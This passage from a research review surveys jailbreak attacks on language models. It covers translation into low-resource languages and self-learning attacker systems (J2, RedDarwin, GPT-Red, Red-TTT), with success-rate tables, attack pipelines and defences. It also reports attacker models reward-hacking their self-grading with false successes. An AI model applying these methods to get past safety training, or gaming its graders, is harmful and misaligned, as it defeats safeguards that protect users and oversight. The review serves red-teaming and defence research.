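SmoothLLM, with ten copies and a 20% change rate, reduced TriageFuzz's success rate at 25 queries by 11 to 26.5 percentage points on the six open models. Chen and colleagues write that TriageFuzz still did better against this defence than the older methods did without it. This was true for four of the six models in their results at 25 queries. On Qwen2.5-7B, TriageFuzz fell to 68.0% under SmoothLLM, below TAP's undefended 76.0%, and on Qwen2.5-3B it fell to 72.5%, below TAP's 81.5%.

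GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the newest closed models in the comparison, date from 2024. Their developers have since released several generations of newer models with different safety training, so the rates of 84% and 80.5% cannot be assumed to hold for the models of late 2026.

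## Translation-based attacks: the request in a language with little safety training

Rule-based attacks spend their queries looking for a new wording. A translation-based attack keeps the wording and changes the language. The basic version has three steps:

1. A translation service turns the English request into a low-resource language, such as Zulu.
2. The attacker sends the translation to the target model once.
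3. The translation service turns the reply back into English.

In the soup example, the target would receive "How do I make the tomato soup?" in Zulu, with no role-play or persuasion added. The attacker needs only black-box access and doesn't have to know any Zulu. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) reports that Google's translation service cost two cents per 1,000 characters and covered 77 low-resource languages.

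This method does not refine prompts iteratively, although Xu and Parhi include iterative refinement in their definition of a direct attack. An attacker whose request fails in Zulu can try Hmong, but the failed attempt does not change the Hmong prompt.

### Why a change of language can get past refusal training

Yong and colleagues treat the attack as a case of mismatched generalisation, since safety training is mostly in English. The attack therefore works only in languages that the target model can process well enough to interpret the request and write an answer, but to which its refusal training carries over poorly. This excludes English and languages in which the model has very little ability.

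Yong and colleagues saw only GPT-4's replies, and they say their tests show how the attack works but not why. Later researchers have looked inside open models. *Minionese*, a benchmark presented at ICML in 2026, traces jailbreaks in low-resource languages to the geometry of the model's internal representations. Harmful content in these languages passes through a misaligned subspace (a set of directions in those representations), and the model fails to refuse.

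A repair method called Sparse Weight Editing offers some support for this account. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes how the method finds the small share of weights that carry safety behaviour in a well-resourced language, then maps the model's representations of harmful requests in low-resource languages onto the matching subspace. This lowered attack success in low-resource languages in two model families, with almost no effect on general reasoning. For the mapping to work, the models must already have represented these requests in a usable form.

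### GPT-4 in twelve languages

Yong and colleagues translated the 520 requests of AdvBench into twelve languages and sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, with randomness turned off. Human annotators labeled each reply as a success if it engaged with the request on topic, as unclear if it was nonsense or gave neither harmful content nor a refusal, and otherwise as a refusal.

| Language | Resource level | Success | Refusal | Unclear |
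| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zulu | Low | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | Low | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | Low | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | Low | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | Medium | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Thai | Medium | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Hebrew | Medium | 7.1% | 91.9% | 1.0% |
| Ukrainian | Medium | 2.3% | 96.0% | 1.7% |
| Hindi | High | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
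| Arabic | High | 3.7% | 93.9% | 2.5% |
| Mandarin | High | 2.7% | 96.0% | 1.4% |
| Italian | High | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| English | – | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4 refused fewer than one in twenty requests in Hmong, but attacks in Zulu succeeded almost twice as often as those in Hmong. GPT-4 often responded to a Hmong or Guarani request by naming the language or translating the request into English instead of answering it. A judge that counted every response other than a refusal as a success would have ranked Hmong as the best language for the attack.

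### Counting several languages as one attack

The best-known figure from this study is 79%, which no single language reached. It is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of the four low-resource languages. If successes in different languages were independent, with rates p₁ to p₄, the earlier formula for repeated attempts would become:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

For the low-resource group this gives 1 − 0.469 × 0.569 × 0.712 × 0.840, or about 84%. The same calculation for the other groups, beside what Yong and colleagues measured, gives:

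| Group of four | Average language | Best language | Combined, if independent | Combined, as measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-resource | 35.2% | 53.1% | 84.0% | 79.0% |
| Medium-resource | 8.3% | 13.3% | 29.5% | 21.9% |
| High-resource | 3.4% | 6.5% | 12.9% | 11.0% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts because GPT-4 tends to refuse some requests in every language, so successes in different languages aren't independent. Even so, combining four languages more than doubles the average rate in each group, although no single translation works any better.

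The number of attempts per request affects the claim that translation matches the strongest attacks of its time. Yong and colleagues compared translation's 79% success rate with 55.8% for a popular role-play template, but translation had four attempts and the template had one. With one attempt each, translation into Zulu succeeded about as often as the template (53.1% and 55.8%). The 79% figure also assumes that someone reads the four replies and picks out the one that worked.

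A single undisguised prompt in Zulu worked about as well as an elaborate role-play scenario. Yong and colleagues told OpenAI about the weakness before publishing.

### MultiJail: accidental and deliberate jailbreaks

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published a similar finding the same month in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. They first tested 15 harmful prompts in 30 languages and found that ChatGPT's rate of unsafe replies rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. They then built a larger dataset, MultiJail, with 315 English requests that native speakers translated into nine other languages.

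The dataset supports two tests. In the unintentional scenario, the model receives the translated request alone, as it might from an ordinary speaker of that language. In the intentional scenario, an attacker puts an English role-play template from a jailbreak-sharing site before the translated request. GPT-4 judged the replies after machine translation into English. Its verdicts had agreed closely with human labels in the first experiment (Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

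| Unsafe replies | ChatGPT, request alone | GPT-4, request alone | ChatGPT, with template | GPT-4, with template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% | 72.1% | 28.3% |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.3% | 3.6% | 81.9% | 40.2% |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.3% | 4.1% | 81.5% | 37.1% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.9% | 10.2% | 79.4% | 44.8% |
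| At least one of the nine languages | 44.8% | 27.3% | 99.4% | 79.1% |

When given the request alone, models produced unsafe replies about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Rates also varied widely within the low-resource group. ChatGPT's average for that group comes largely from Bengali, at 28.3%, while Swahili had the same rate as Vietnamese (7.9%), well below Thai's 18.1%. The amount of text available in a language is therefore only a rough guide to how reliably a model refuses harmful requests in it.

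The template raised ChatGPT's rate of unsafe responses in English from under 1% to 72%, and translating the request added only about nine points on average. With the template, a language's resource level no longer made a consistent difference. When Deng and colleagues translated the template as well, ChatGPT's rate fell from 80.9% to 58.7%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They suggest that the model no longer fully understood its instructions.

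For the same version of GPT-4, Yong and colleagues report 79% across their low-resource languages, while Deng and colleagues report 22.9% across theirs. The choice of languages probably explains most of this difference. Zulu and Scots Gaelic, the two languages in which GPT-4 was weakest, are not in MultiJail. Both studies tested Bengali and found almost the same rate (13.3% and 12.7%), but Yong and colleagues class it as medium-resource and Deng and colleagues as low-resource. The studies also used different requests and judges, so the match on Bengali may be partly luck.

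Deng and colleagues also replaced the human translations with machine translations. ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose slightly, from 10.2% to 11.2%, so an attacker gains nothing by hiring a translator, at least for these nine languages.

### What the translated replies contain

Yong and colleagues report that many of GPT-4's replies were coherent, on topic and harmful once translated back, but less detailed than its replies to the role-play template in English. Some replies were unclear because GPT-4 misread the request. For example, it sometimes took "script", meaning a computer program, to mean the script of a play.

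Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the 43% success rate for Scots Gaelic while working on *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, but GPT-4's replies were generally vacuous or incoherent. Yong and colleagues had printed the opening of one reply as an example, and Souly and colleagues found that the full replies contained nothing a person could act on. The two accounts partly reflect different standards, since a reply can engage with a request and still be useless, but on either standard 43% is not the share of requests for which Scots Gaelic produced real help.

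StrongREJECT, the judge that came out of this work, scores each reply by a formula:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two are ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A reply that only translates the request back into English therefore scores close to 0. Souly and colleagues compared judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies to a range of jailbreaks, including translation. On a scale from 0 to 1, a rule that looks for refusal phrases scored replies 0.48 too high on average, while their own judge was off by 0.01.

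The attack depends on how well the target model knows the language, so it works poorly on small models. Nguyen and colleagues used the same four languages as Yong and colleagues and kept the best of the four replies. Their three judges disagreed widely about low-resource attacks, but according to the Qwen3 judge, translation reduced the share of requests that Vicuna-7B answered harmfully from 24% in plain English to 6%.

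Deng and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran MultiJail on another Vicuna-7B model. Unsafe replies fell from 57.1% in English to 28.8% in the low-resource languages, while invalid ones rose from 5.1% to 61.8%. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) likewise attributes low attack success rates in Swahili to the models' failure to write coherent text. A low rate of harmful replies in a low-resource language may therefore reflect the model's poor command of that language, and the rate could rise as the model improves. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues more broadly that multilingual safety tests often fail to distinguish failures of safety from failures of grammar.

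It is hard to measure how much quality a jailbreak costs, because few people can grade a harmful answer and nobody wants to publish the answer key. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) got around this in *The Jailbreak Tax* by making models refuse something harmless. They instructed Llama 3.1 70B not to answer mathematics questions, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and checked whether the answers were right. Their measure leaves out refusals:

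jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

The translation attacks used Chinese, Serbian and Swahili. On the hardest level of a set of competition problems, the tax, or relative loss of accuracy, was more than 40%. The model normally solved 44.5% of these problems, so a 40% tax would leave it solving about 27%. PAIR's tax on the same problems was more than 80%, so a readable English prompt can reduce accuracy more than translation does. Mathematics is also a strict test, since one mistranslated number can make the answer wrong, whereas a recipe can still be usable if a sentence is clumsy.

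### Results from 2025 and 2026

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, repeated the basic attack on seven commercial models from 2024 and early 2025. They machine-translated MultiJail into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu and kept 47 requests that translated especially well. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies to more than 10% of the requests in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the effect of language on harmful replies was not statistically significant. With so few requests, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

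Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation alone has become mostly ineffective, and they contrast their results with the 83.5% rate that Deng and colleagues found for ChatGPT in Swahili. But that rate is for requests combined with a role-play template. For the request alone, ChatGPT's rate in Swahili was 7.9% in 2023, so Marx and Dunaiski's results show no improvement in that language. The Zulu results support their conclusion better, because GPT-4 answered 53% of the Zulu requests in 2023, while GPT-4o stayed at or below 10% in their test, though the requests were different.

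Conversations of several turns were far more successful. The attacks used 55 conversations in which people had already jailbroken a model in English, and a program sent the translated messages one after another. Native speakers then took over from the program, correcting the translation of the first message and adapting the later ones to the model's replies.

| Language | Program sends fixed messages | Native speaker adapts |
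| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

In the first column, every translation did worse than the English original. The conversation was getting past the refusals, and changing the language mostly made it less effective. Zulu and Xhosa also produced more gibberish and irrelevant replies, which Marx and Dunaiski attribute to poor machine translation.

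They also call translation quality the critical factor in these attacks. The second column doesn't establish that, because the rate rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation, and that was more than in Zulu or Xhosa. Much of the gain probably came from having a person who could respond to a refusal. The speakers also tested only three of the models, while the automated averages seem to cover all seven.

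Governments have begun to test multilingual safeguards together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2025) describes one such exercise in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, with participants from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and several other governments. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and covered five categories of harm. Safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on testing for weapons and hacking risks by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

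Model judges and human experts in the exercise also disagreed substantially in several languages, most in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese is a high-resource language by Deng and colleagues' measure, so a developer can't assume that an automated judge is reliable in every language in which the target model is fluent.

The new benchmark *Minionese* sorts 18 languages into four tiers by resources and finds a sharp change in safety between the second and third tiers in every model it covers. Deng and colleagues' averages had suggested a more gradual decline. *Minionese* also finds that prompts mixing languages remain effective even in the lowest tier. Plain translation may be less effective there, as it was with Hmong, because the model handles the language too poorly. A mixed prompt keeps part of the request in a language that the model handles well.

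Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that the gap between English and low-resource languages persists, and that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than languages from other regions. Some of the evidence they cite is old, including the 79% for GPT-4 and a test in which mixed-language prompts succeeded 67.2% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 40.3% on GPT-4. Results from newer models suggest a smaller gap for plain translated requests.

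They also point out that a benchmark translated from English misses dangers that English speakers never ask about. In one study they review, Hausa speakers got answers from the open model GPT-OSS-20B that described toxic local products as safe for people, even though nobody had attacked the model. To try to cover such cases, LinguaSafe, a benchmark in twelve languages, includes prompts that people wrote in the language itself.

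### Safety training in more languages

An obvious defence is to train the model to refuse in more languages. Deng and colleagues tried this with a method called Self-Defence, in which ChatGPT wrote its own training data. It used a few English examples to produce 50 pairs of requests and replies, 30% of them about unsafe requests and the rest about ordinary ones. It then translated them into the nine MultiJail languages, which gave 500 pairs including the English originals. Fine-tuning on these pairs reduced ChatGPT's rate of unsafe replies from 10.2% to 4.0% for requests alone and from 80.9% to 60.0% for requests with the template.

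The training also made the model worse at other tasks. Deng and colleagues varied the share of safety examples and measured accuracy on two multilingual tests, one of logical relations between sentences and one of common sense.

| Share of safety examples | Safe replies, request alone | Safe replies, with template | Accuracy on the two tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 82.3% | 37.0% | 46.7% |
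| 30% | 93.0% | 34.0% | 41.4% |
| 70% | 95.3% | 69.0% | 40.8% |
| 100% | 97.7% | 83.7% | 35.3% |

Training only on safety examples lowered accuracy by 11 points. Deng and colleagues suspect that the training replies, mostly a refusal with a short explanation, had too little content. The samples are small, about 30 items per language, but the results raise doubt about the main finding. With the template, the model trained without safety examples gave slightly more safe replies than the one trained with 30%. Both did much better than the original ChatGPT, which gave safe replies 17.6% of the time in the full test, so some of the improvement may have come from fine-tuning of any kind.

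Weak refusals and crude attempts to fix them both harm people who speak these languages. If refusals are weak in Bengali, a Bengali speaker is more likely to get a dangerous answer to an ordinary question, but if the developer corrects this with crude training, the same person gets a less capable model. Neither accuracy test measured how often the model refused harmless questions, which is the problem users would notice first.

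*Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that changing the prompt alone cut ChatGPT's unsafe replies to non-English requests by 42% on XSafety, a benchmark in ten languages. *All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced XSafety, acknowledges that its remedies do not solve the problem and that ChatGPT, which it used to judge the replies, is not entirely accurate.

Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study that trained open models on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini. This training improved resistance to jailbreaks only after the researchers removed ambiguous refusals from the data. When those refusals were left in, it raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 points. Filtering also helped in Hindi, where 40,000 filtered examples did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

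### Screening in the user's language or in English

A developer can also put a guard model in front of the target model instead of changing the target itself. An English-centred guard has the same weakness in other languages as the target, so several groups have trained guards on local data. SEALGuard, which covers nine languages and draws on a benchmark of 266,000 prompts, improved the rate of successful defence by 48% over Llama Guard, according to Lemofouet and colleagues. LionGuard 2, a filter for Singapore, performed worse when its developers added naively translated training data.

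Few languages have that much local data. The alternative is to translate each incoming message into English and screen the translation. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a comparison in which this approach beat multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. However, the comparison covered toxic language, which can often be recognised from individual words, and jailbreak requests may be harder to detect.

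Screening in English is also subject to translation errors. Another study in the review found that some harms change meaning in translation, so safety systems miss them. A poor translation can also make an ordinary user's harmless question look dangerous, causing the guard to block it. This would happen most often to speakers of the languages that translate worst, and the extra translation step would also delay every message they send.

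## Self-learning attacks: attackers that improve from their own failures

A self-learning attack keeps information from each attempt and uses it to change its strategy, unlike a translation-based attack. Xu and Parhi's only example is J2, but many other attackers fit this description. They differ mainly in where they store what they have learned.

Suppose a target refuses two approaches to getting the soup recipe but reveals it after a third. The attacker model can keep all three transcripts in its context (the text a language model reads before it writes) and use them in its next attempt. A program can also save the third approach in a library and try it later on the restaurant's bread recipe, or adjust the attacker model's weights to make it more likely to write prompts like the third.

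PAIR, TAP and J2 all keep failed attempts in the attacker's context while working on a request, then start afresh for the next one. Of the three, only J2's attacker can choose a new strategy after a failure.

### J2: failures kept in the context

Capable closed models usually refuse to help with jailbreaking, so earlier researchers relied on open or uncensored models as attackers. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) turned refusal-trained models into attackers. One of the researchers, an experienced red teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its faults), persuaded a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as an attacker. The same conversation then worked unchanged on ten of the twelve other models they tried.

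After this step the attacker works without human help and with only black-box access to the target. It repeats a cycle of three stages:

1. **Planning.** The attacker model receives the request and a strategy, or an instruction to choose its own strategy, and writes a plan.
2. **Attack.** It holds a conversation of a few turns with the target, which cannot see the plan.
3. **Debrief.** GPT-4o, acting as the judge, gives a verdict with a reason. The attacker model then writes down how it could improve.

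After a failure, the whole cycle stays in the attacker's context. Each strategy gets up to ten cycles, because Kritz and colleagues found that further cycles added little. After the last cycle, the program clears the record of failures and moves to the next strategy. In the main test, the attacker began with strategies of its own and then tried eight that human red teamers had written. With six turns per conversation, this allows up to 540 messages per request (9 × 10 × 6), compared with 90 for PAIR and 400 for TAP.

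In early runs, the attacker model graded its own attempts. Kritz and colleagues read the transcripts and found many false successes, which they describe as reward hacking, where a model satisfies the measure of success without achieving the goal. They therefore had GPT-4o grade the attempts instead. The attacker could read GPT-4o's reasons and learn to satisfy it too, so OpenAI's reasoning model o3 rechecked every reported success under instructions that no attacker saw. However, o3 was also the attacker in some runs, where it rechecked its own jailbreaks.

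The main test used 200 requests from HarmBench. As the attacker, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 97.5% of them against GPT-4o, matching the expert human red teamers. The best attacker model against the more robust Claude 3.5 Sonnet was o3, at 60.5%, though some older attacks did better. These rates include requests on which the attacker succeeded only with a human-written strategy, and such strategies helped most against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

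Kritz and colleagues also had models attack copies of themselves, on 50 requests and without the human strategies. They report that success rates rose over twelve months by 28% for Claude models and by 66% for both Gemini and OpenAI models. A user may therefore be able to get a model that refuses a request to find a way around its own refusal. Better attacks could have produced the rise even if refusals did not weaken, because each newer model was also a newer attacker.

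### How much an attacker learns from its context

More cycles would raise J2's success rate even if the attacker learned nothing. But if ten independent cycles together succeeded on 90% of requests, the first cycle alone would succeed on about 21%. Kritz and colleagues report that no attacker produced a useful attack on GPT-4o in its first cycle, so the recorded failures probably contributed to the later successes. Reasoning models also improved faster across cycles than other models.

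A more direct test compares the same attacker with and without its record of failures, using the same number of queries. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, ran this comparison at OpenAI with an internal model that had no refusal training. The attacker had to make a target break its developer's instructions. It succeeded more often when it could build on earlier attempts, and the benefit grew with the number of queries.

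Two other studies found less benefit from feedback. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, ran PAIR with two small attacker models and changed the judge that supplied the feedback. Better judges picked out the strongest prompt more reliably, but the share of requests with at least one success in 25 attempts hardly changed. The attackers apparently made little use of the scores. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Red-TTT*, allowed each attack method 120 prompts, written by attackers built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Prompts written without feedback succeeded on 55.9% of requests on average, compared with 13.8% for PAIR and 14.7% for TAP.

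The most likely explanation is that learning from context requires a capable attacker model. A strong model can infer from ten refusals what triggers them, while a small one may repeat itself, as PAIR's attacker did in long conversations. The four studies also used different tasks and targets, so this remains a guess.

### Reasoning models with a single instruction

J2 needs a skilled person at the start, but a later study did without one. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models the same written instructions and had them attack nine target models. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and the targets could not see the attackers' reasoning. In each conversation, the attacker had ten turns to get an answer to one of 70 harmful requests. Three judge models scored every reply from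 0 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success, which required guidance a layperson could follow.

Hagendorff and colleagues report an overall success rate of 97.14%. This is the share of requests, 68 of 70, on which at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced a top score. The rates for individual models, which appear to be pooled in the same way, vary much more:

| Model | Role | Requests with a top score |
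| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker | 90.0% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | Attacker | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Target | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | Target | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | Target | 61.4% |
| o4-mini | Target | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Target | 32.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target | 2.9% |

As a control, Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly to the targets. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate of top scores, at 4.3%. The control allowed one reply per request, while four attackers with ten turns each got forty replies, so some of the difference comes from the number of attempts.

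Qwen3 235B did badly because it often told the target what it was planning, and sometimes misunderstood its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 had a similar problem in J2's set-up, where it took the harmful request as addressed to itself and refused. But under Hagendorff and colleagues' instructions, it was the best attacker of the four. Whether a model agrees to attack may therefore depend on the instructions it is given.

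These attackers learn less than J2 does. They adapt to the target's replies within a conversation but retain nothing for the next one, and their strategies mostly came from the instructions.

### Libraries of strategies

Panfilov and colleagues point out that people who jailbreak models carry a trick that worked from one request to the next, which an attacker that starts afresh each time cannot do. AutoDAN-Turbo (2024), an early attempt to automate this, explores strategies by itself and reuses the successful ones on later requests.

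AutoDAN-Turbo has performed modestly in later comparisons. Panfilov and colleagues cite a direct comparison in which TAP was more effective, although TAP has no library. In Hu and colleagues' test on Llama 3 8B, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 27.0% of the HarmBench requests, while the best of the older methods reached 44.5%. A library helps only if its strategies still work on the current target and the attacker can apply them.

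Newer systems such as JailbreakSkill, MemoAttack and RedEvoAgent also store attack knowledge for reuse. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and stores each attack as a working program. A written strategy might describe an approach to the soup recipe in a sentence. A program also specifies how many messages to send, which other models to call, and what to do after a partial refusal, each of which can be improved separately.

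RedDarwin started with a library of 47 programs that reproduce published jailbreaks. A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software, then created new programs by revising one, combining two, or writing one without being given one to start from. The agent ran each candidate on 50 AdvBench requests against four models, read the transcripts, and changed the code again. A candidate joined the library only if it did better than the programs it came from or, if it didn't come from any, better than related ones. The system deleted rejected candidates but kept the record of how they failed.

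To choose which programs to combine, RedDarwin looks at how well their earlier offspring did. It draws a value for each program i from a probability distribution and favours high values:

θᵢ ~ Beta(1 + sum of offspring success rates, 1 + sum of offspring failure rates)

Suppose a program has three offspring with success rates of 90%, 80% and 70%. Its distribution is Beta(3.4, 1.6), with an average of 0.68. A program without offspring has Beta(1, 1), which averages 0.5 but is equally likely to give any value from 0 to 1, so the search still tries it fairly often. A weak attack can often be chosen as a parent if its offspring are strong.

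Revision improved 44 of the 47 original programs and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. One method that replaced words with emoji rose from 0.5% to 60.5%. Ma and colleagues conclude that an attack can stop working while the idea behind it remains useful. Programs made by combining two others beat the better of the two by 10.7 points on average.

Those rates come from the same requests and targets that guided the changes, so they probably overstate how well the new programs work. Ma and colleagues then froze the library and tested its best programs on 50 other requests. The selected new programs averaged 76.3%, compared with 38.5% for the best of the originals. On three models not used in development, the new programs averaged 64.6% and the originals 37.5%. Individual programs were less dependable, and one that had scored 96.5% during development scored only 12% on Gemini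 3.8 Flash.

In a further test, coding agents could choose programs from the library and adapt them, with ten queries per request. One agent, built on Kimi K3, had a success rate of 100% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, all models from 2026. It beat TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo and JailbreakSkill on all three models. On GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, it did better with its first query than any of those methods did with all ten.

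To test how much the library contributes, Ma and colleagues removed it and tried 20 of the requests on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Kimi agent's success rate was 25% with no library, 50% with the 47 original programs and 75% with the whole collection. An agent built on Grok 4.6 improved less, from 30% to 50%. Each request accounts for five percentage points, but the Kimi agent's gain is too large to be explained by one or two requests.

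The ten queries don't include those used to build the library. The 100% on GPT-5.6 Sol may also be partly due to RedDarwin's practice on GPT-5.6 Luna, a related model. The judge was a version of DeepSeek-V4 Flash, another of the practice targets. Ma and colleagues report that the judge agreed strongly with human labels on a sample.

### Attackers trained before the attack

An attacker model can also store what it learns in its weights, usually through reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a prompt, and a judge evaluates the reply. The training program turns that verdict into a reward and adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-reward prompts more likely. After training, the attacker no longer needs the transcripts.

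Hu and colleagues compared Jailbreak-R1, an attacker that other researchers trained this way in 2025, with Qwen2.5-7B, the model it is based on, which had no such training. With one prompt per request, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 5.5% of requests, averaged over four targets, and Jailbreak-R1 on 10.1%. With 120 prompts per request and no further learning, the rates rose to 38.1% and 61.4%, so the number of attempts made more difference than the training.

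Even a very small attacker model may benefit from self-learning. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated with later work, describes investigator agents, which are trained by reinforcement learning to elicit chosen behaviours from a target model. Some have only one billion parameters and still jailbreak much larger models.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red on a far larger scale. OpenAI built it mainly to find prompt injections, with jailbreaks as a smaller part of the training. The attacker started from GPT-5.5 and learned by self-play, in which attacker and targets train against each other:

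1. The program picks a scenario, a target model and a goal for the attacker.
2. The attacker tries out ideas on the target, sees its replies and often its log probabilities, and submits one final attack.
3. Automatic checks give the attacker no reward if it broke the rules, for instance by changing text that a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the target earns one if it resists and completes its own task.
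5. The program updates both models.

For jailbreaks, a scoring guide measures how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. Reinforcement learning tends to exploit any weakness in such a measure, so Wallace and colleagues added two filters. One rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for it in another form. Without this filter, the attacker in the soup example could earn a reward by supplying a recipe and asking for it in French. The other filter rejects prompts that don't look like plausible conversations.

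An attacker trained against a single target often settled on a narrow group of tricks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many targets with different strengths, and the attacker learned to probe each for its own weakness. The resulting variety of attacks is useful for repairing models, but each attack is less likely to transfer. In a test with nine targets, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others.

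### Red-TTT: learning during the attack

Jailbreak-R1's weights no longer change when it attacks a new target, so if none of its usual prompts work on a request, trying more like them will seldom help. Hu and colleagues' method, Red-TTT, continues the training during the attack. TTT stands for test-time training, which means updating a model on the problem it is trying to solve.

For each request, the attack divides its 120 prompts into 15 rounds of eight. After each round, it scores the eight replies and adjusts the adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the attacker model. The updated attacker then generates the next eight prompts. When the attack on a request ends, the program resets the adapter, so nothing carries over to the next request.

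The reward is a graded score, because a yes-or-no score would give the attacker nothing to learn from when all eight prompts fail. The score rises as the reply becomes more specific and convincing. It falls when the prompt drifts from the request, a fault that TAP's topic pruning also addresses.

The attack needs only one success, so Hu and colleagues wanted the attacker to learn from its best prompt in each round and not from the average one. The update gives prompt i, with reward rᵢ, the weight

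Aᵢ = exp(β rᵢ) / Σ exp(β rⱼ) − 1/n

where n is the number of prompts compared and β controls how strongly the best ones dominate. Prompts with a positive weight become more likely and those with a negative weight less likely. Suppose four prompts earn 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and β is 5. Their weights are −0.24, −0.18, −0.14 and +0.56. The third prompt did better than the average of 0.45, and a common update rule would have encouraged it, but here only the best prompt gains. The attack raises β from round to round, which leaves the first rounds freer to explore.

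Hu and colleagues ran Red-TTT from three starting points on four targets: Llama 3 8B, gpt-oss-20b, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These are the average success rates over the four targets on HarmBench:

| Starting point | One prompt | 120 prompts, fixed weights | 120 prompts, Red-TTT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained attacker | 5.5% | 38.1% | 57.3% |
| ReNeLLM, a rewriting method | 10.0% | 68.3% | 80.9% |
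| Jailbreak-R1 | 10.1% | 61.4% | 79.0% |
| Average | 8.5% | 55.9% | 72.4% |

Red-TTT did better in all twelve combinations, by 9 to 23 points. Jailbreak-R1 gained about as much as the untrained attacker, so learning during the attack still helps an attacker that was trained beforehand. Without updates, the untrained attacker would have needed about 17 times as many prompts to match Red-TTT on Llama 3 8B. Hu and colleagues measured this multiple for one combination and don't claim it holds for others.

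Red-TTT is sensitive to its settings. On the same combination, it reached 66.0% with its standard settings, against 49.0% for fixed weights. Hu and colleagues got 46.0% when they used three groups of 40 prompts, though other divisions, such as five groups of 24, might also work. Using the common update rule gave 50.0%, and removing the store of the best earlier prompts gave 46.0%. Each of these changes removed most or all of the benefit, so Red-TTT might have to be tuned again for other uses, which would take more queries.

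The attacker may also have learned to exploit errors in the classifier used for its reward, which also helped decide the final success rate. Hu and colleagues had a Gemini model regrade the untrained attacker's results by two other standards, and Red-TTT still came out ahead, so the classifier's errors are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

### The capability gap

If stronger models are better at finding jailbreaks, progress in AI helps attackers. It may also make targets harder to jailbreak, since a more capable model is better at recognising what a user wants. Panfilov and colleagues measured both effects across more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They removed the refusal training from 22 open models, so that the attackers' own refusals would not affect the results, and used these models as attackers in PAIR, TAP and two other methods. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI,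 Google and Anthropic.

Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. The most successful attackers tended to do particularly well on social-science questions, such as those on psychology. The researchers suspect that persuasion explains this link, but a correlation with exam scores cannot prove it.

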